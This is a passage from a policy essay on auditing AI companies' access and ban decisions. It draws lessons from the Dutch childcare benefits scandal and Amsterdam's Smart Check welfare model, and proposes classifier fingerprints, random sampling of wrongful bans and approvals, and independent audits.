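4. The panel calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches, the company has not swapped or altered the classifier since it published the fingerprint.

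The panel can then run the tester's requests through the classifier and check whether the scores match. With a more advanced method, called a zero-knowledge proof, the panel could confirm that the committed classifier produced her score without seeing the classifier. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and modern classifiers are very large, so a confidential rerun is probably more practical.

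These methods show that the company fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They do not show that the rules are good. Robodebt could have passed such a test because it averaged everyone's income in the same way.

Citron's testing proposal would help with bad rules. Independent experts would write many realistic cases with known right answers, and the agency would run them before launch and after every policy change. For an access gate, working security testers and biologists could write several hundred legitimate requests, mixed with dangerous ones. The experts should keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or the company might tune its classifier to pass them. Even a few requests about reverse engineering one's own devices might have exposed the problem that later caused log4j to lose an account.

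### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. The model used dozens of facts about each applicant, including the number of children, to estimate how likely the application was to contain a mistake.

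One of those facts was whether the applicant was Dutch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the Dutch data protection authority, found that the model used this fact from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Combined with other risk factors, it made a foreign applicant more likely to face a manual check. The authority held that this was discriminatory and that the tax office could have assessed risk less intrusively. It reached the same conclusion about the use of nationality in investigations of organized fraud. The government admitted the violations, and the authority fined it €2.75 million.

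The tax office had also stored the second nationalities of Dutch citizens without needing them, and in May 2018 it still held this information on 1.4 million people. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that this affected their chances of getting an allowance. According to the later decision, which is more precise, the risk model counted people as foreign only if they had no Dutch nationality, although fraud investigators generally looked up second nationalities.

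The employees who checked high-risk applications could not see why the model had given someone a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents who asked what was wrong usually got no answer. The model also changed as it learned, so explaining an old score would have required knowing which version had produced it.

The tax office could reclaim a parent's whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake such as a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share. If it had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer parents often owed the most, since the state had covered up to 96% of their costs. The tax office was also under pressure to recover enough money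 to pay for its fraud detection.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward.

It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused. Amnesty attributes the scandal to a mixture of harsh rules, poor information and official indifference. An unbiased model would still have sent some parents to an office that demanded all the money back over a missing signature. But the model influenced which parents were sent there, and a stored list of the factors behind each score would have let an auditor discover much sooner that nationality was one of them.

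### Counting wrongful refusals

Appeal figures cannot show how often a company is wrong. Two companies could each report 10,000 bans, 350 appeals and 37 reversals but have very different error rates. At one, only 40 bans might be wrong, with nearly all of those users appealing successfully. At the other, 2,000 bans might be wrong, but most of those users never appealed and reviewers rejected many of the appeals from the rest.

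People draw strong conclusions from such figures anyway. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's totals that appeals were almost useless.

A random sample gives a much better answer. Suppose Anthropic checked 300 of its 11.4 million bans from the first half of 2026, chosen at random, and found no mistakes. If 1% of all the bans were wrong, the chance of picking 300 correct ones would be:

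0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If Anthropic checked a random sample of 300 bans and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its bans were wrong. With 11.4 million bans, that could still mean 114,000 people were wrongly banned. If it found no mistakes in 3,000 cases, the limit would fall to about 0.1%, or 11,400 people.

Anthropic has already reviewed the bans that people appealed, so it would learn most from checking the roughly 11 million that nobody appealed. If it checked a random sample of 3,000 and found 60 mistakes, it would estimate an error rate of 2%, with a 95% range of about 1.5% to 2.5%. That would mean between 165,000 and 275,000 wrongful bans, compared with the 42,000 it reversed on appeal. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one reviewer.

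This sample would reveal almost nothing about people like the tester. If 4,000 of the bans were for suspected cyberattacks, a random sample of 3,000 would probably include only one of them. The company should sample cybersecurity and biology bans separately. If it checked 300 of the 4,000 cyberattack bans and found 30 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be about 10%, with a range of 7% to 13%. The company should do the same for rejected applications, failed identity checks and blocked requests.

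Reviewers would also need evidence that the company does not have, because a reviewer who saw only the tester's requests might well agree with the classifier. The company should write to the users in the sample and invite them to explain, but it should not treat silence as guilt, which Michigan did. If 30 of the 300 sampled bans were clearly wrong and 60 remained uncertain, the company should report that between 10% and 30% were wrong. The precautions suggested for appeal reviewers, such as test cases with known answers, would also help here.

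### Counting wrongful approvals

A company can also check the people it let in by choosing approved accounts at random, reviewing their documents again, phoning their clients, and looking at how they have used the model. But if only one approved user in 1,000 is malicious, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing them all. It makes sense to check a larger share of the riskier accounts, such as new firms with a single client, and then adjust the totals so that these accounts don't count for too much.

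Test applications may be more informative. The company could hire people to apply with forged letters and fake businesses, without warning its reviewers. If four of 40 got through, the true pass rate for such forgeries would be between about 3% and 24%. These tests would show how well the checks catch forgeries, but not how many real forgers apply.

The harm caused by wrongful approvals is harder to determine. An approved attacker uses the results somewhere else, perhaps months later, and the victim seldom knows which model helped. Investigators also have to ask what the attacker could have done without the model. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic tries to judge this by assessing how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack. But the report covers only selected cases, so readers cannot use it to calculate how often approvals go wrong.

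EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The estimate gives some idea of the size of the wider problem, but it measures revenue rather than people and does not show how many of those customers did anything dangerous. Finding violators can cost a company income, which is one reason not to rely on the company alone to count them.

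A company never sees what a refused person would have done. If it trains its next classifier on past bans, the classifier may learn to repeat old mistakes. For low-risk work, the company could randomly let through one in every 100 flagged requests and see whether anything suspicious followed. It should not try this with requests that might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

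Even a system that passes careful tests can go wrong in use. After the childcare scandal, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025, after the city gave them unusual access to the model and its results.

The city did not let the model use nationality or gender, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and consulted outside experts. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the project anyway. When the city tested the first version on past cases, the model wrongly flagged applicants from immigrant backgrounds more often than others. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other facts can be linked to it. The developers then changed how much weight each past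 case had in the training data, and the difference shrank.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 new applications. The model was again biased, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also showed no clear advantage over the city's caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

With so few applications, chance may explain part of the change. Another likely reason is that the new applicants differed from the people in the old cases. An AI company faces the same risk whenever it updates a classifier or its customers start using a model in new ways. It should therefore sample real decisions after each major update and not rely on tests it ran beforehand. Amsterdam could drop the model early because it measured the results during a trial and was willing to act on them.

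### Keeping records without creating a blacklist

Records can also cause harm. The Dutch tax office for years kept a list of suspected fraudsters, separate from the childcare risk model. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that 270,000 people were on it, many of them wrongly, and that the regulator fined the office €3.7 million. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a summary from the EU's data protection board, lists inaccurate data, excessive storage and poor security among the violations.

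An AI company's audit trail could become a similar list if staff used old flags to judge new applications. The company should keep the trail separate from the systems that make decisions, limit who can open it, and clearly mark every reversed decision. It should also delete the most sensitive parts first, so that thieves have less time to steal a description of the hospital's unfixed flaw. For example, it could keep the text of flagged requests until the time for appeals and sampling has passed, perhaps six months, and the rest of the record for two years.

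Customers with zero-retention contracts are a harder case, because the company has promised not to keep their requests. A commitment could help here too. The company would store a fingerprint of each request, along with the time, the score and the classifier version, while the customer kept the request. If the tester appealed, she could hand over her copy, and the reviewer could check that it matched the fingerprint.

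Asking customers to supply the text of their requests when they appeal protects an honest customer who keeps good records. But an attacker would refuse to hand over the text, and the company could not prove what he had asked for. Companies could let customers choose, when they sign up, either to have an encrypted copy kept of flagged requests only or to accept that they must supply the text themselves if they appeal. Auditors would have to report zero-retention accounts separately, because they could check so few of them.

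Testing for discrimination creates another conflict, because an auditor has to know people's nationalities to find out whether Anthropic suspends Russian passport holders more often than similar users. The Dutch authority objected to using nationality to choose whom to investigate, but an audit would use it to find and correct unfair treatment. The company could keep this information in a separate file that only the auditor can open, so the classifier and appeal reviewers couldn't use it.

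### Who could do the checking

Outside researchers can send test requests and compare the answers, but Kroll and colleagues consider this the weakest way to study a system, because it shows what the system did but not why. A researcher who sent hundreds of requests for exploits might also get banned.

An auditor with inside access could learn far more. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy. European data protection authorities can already demand a company's records, as the Dutch case shows, but they have many other companies to watch and may lack experts on exploits or viruses. A government AI institute would have the expertise and could keep secrets. In the United States, though, officials have helped decide who gets access to some models, so a government auditor might be checking the government's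 own choices.

A private audit firm could avoid that problem but would have a conflict of interest if the company hired and paid it. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the firm and charging the company a fee. Like outside appeal reviewers, the auditors could work on the company's own computers.

The auditors should also draw the sample themselves, since a company that chose the cases could leave out embarrassing ones. The company could publish a fingerprint of its list of refusals every day. If it later removed the tester's case, the list would no longer match that day's fingerprint. This would not catch a refusal the company never recorded, so the auditors could also make test requests and check that the resulting refusals were on the list.

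The auditors could publish the error rates, the number of cases they checked, and the results for each type of refusal. Knowing that, say, 10% of cybersecurity bans are wrong would not help a thief avoid a ban. The pass rate for forged letters is more sensitive because a high figure might encourage forgers. The auditors could give that figure to a regulator first and publish it once the company has fixed the weakness.

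Existing rules require little of this. The EU's Digital Services Act makes many online services publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. However, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain parts of its Claude.ai service, from May to December 2025. Figures for those parts could not show how often the company wrongly refuses developers who use the API or applicants to its Cyber Verification Program. The act requires independent audits only of the largest platforms and search engines.

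Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published an independent audit of its access decisions. Security certifications, which are common among technology companies, mostly check whether a company protects its systems and data. Australia's Royal Commission proposed a public body to audit automated decisions, but only those made by government. Under Illinois's audit law, an auditor might well test whether attackers can get past access controls, but would have less reason to count the legitimate users those controls block. Either company could ask the Illinois auditors to sample refusals too, since the auditors will need confidential access to many of the same safeguards.
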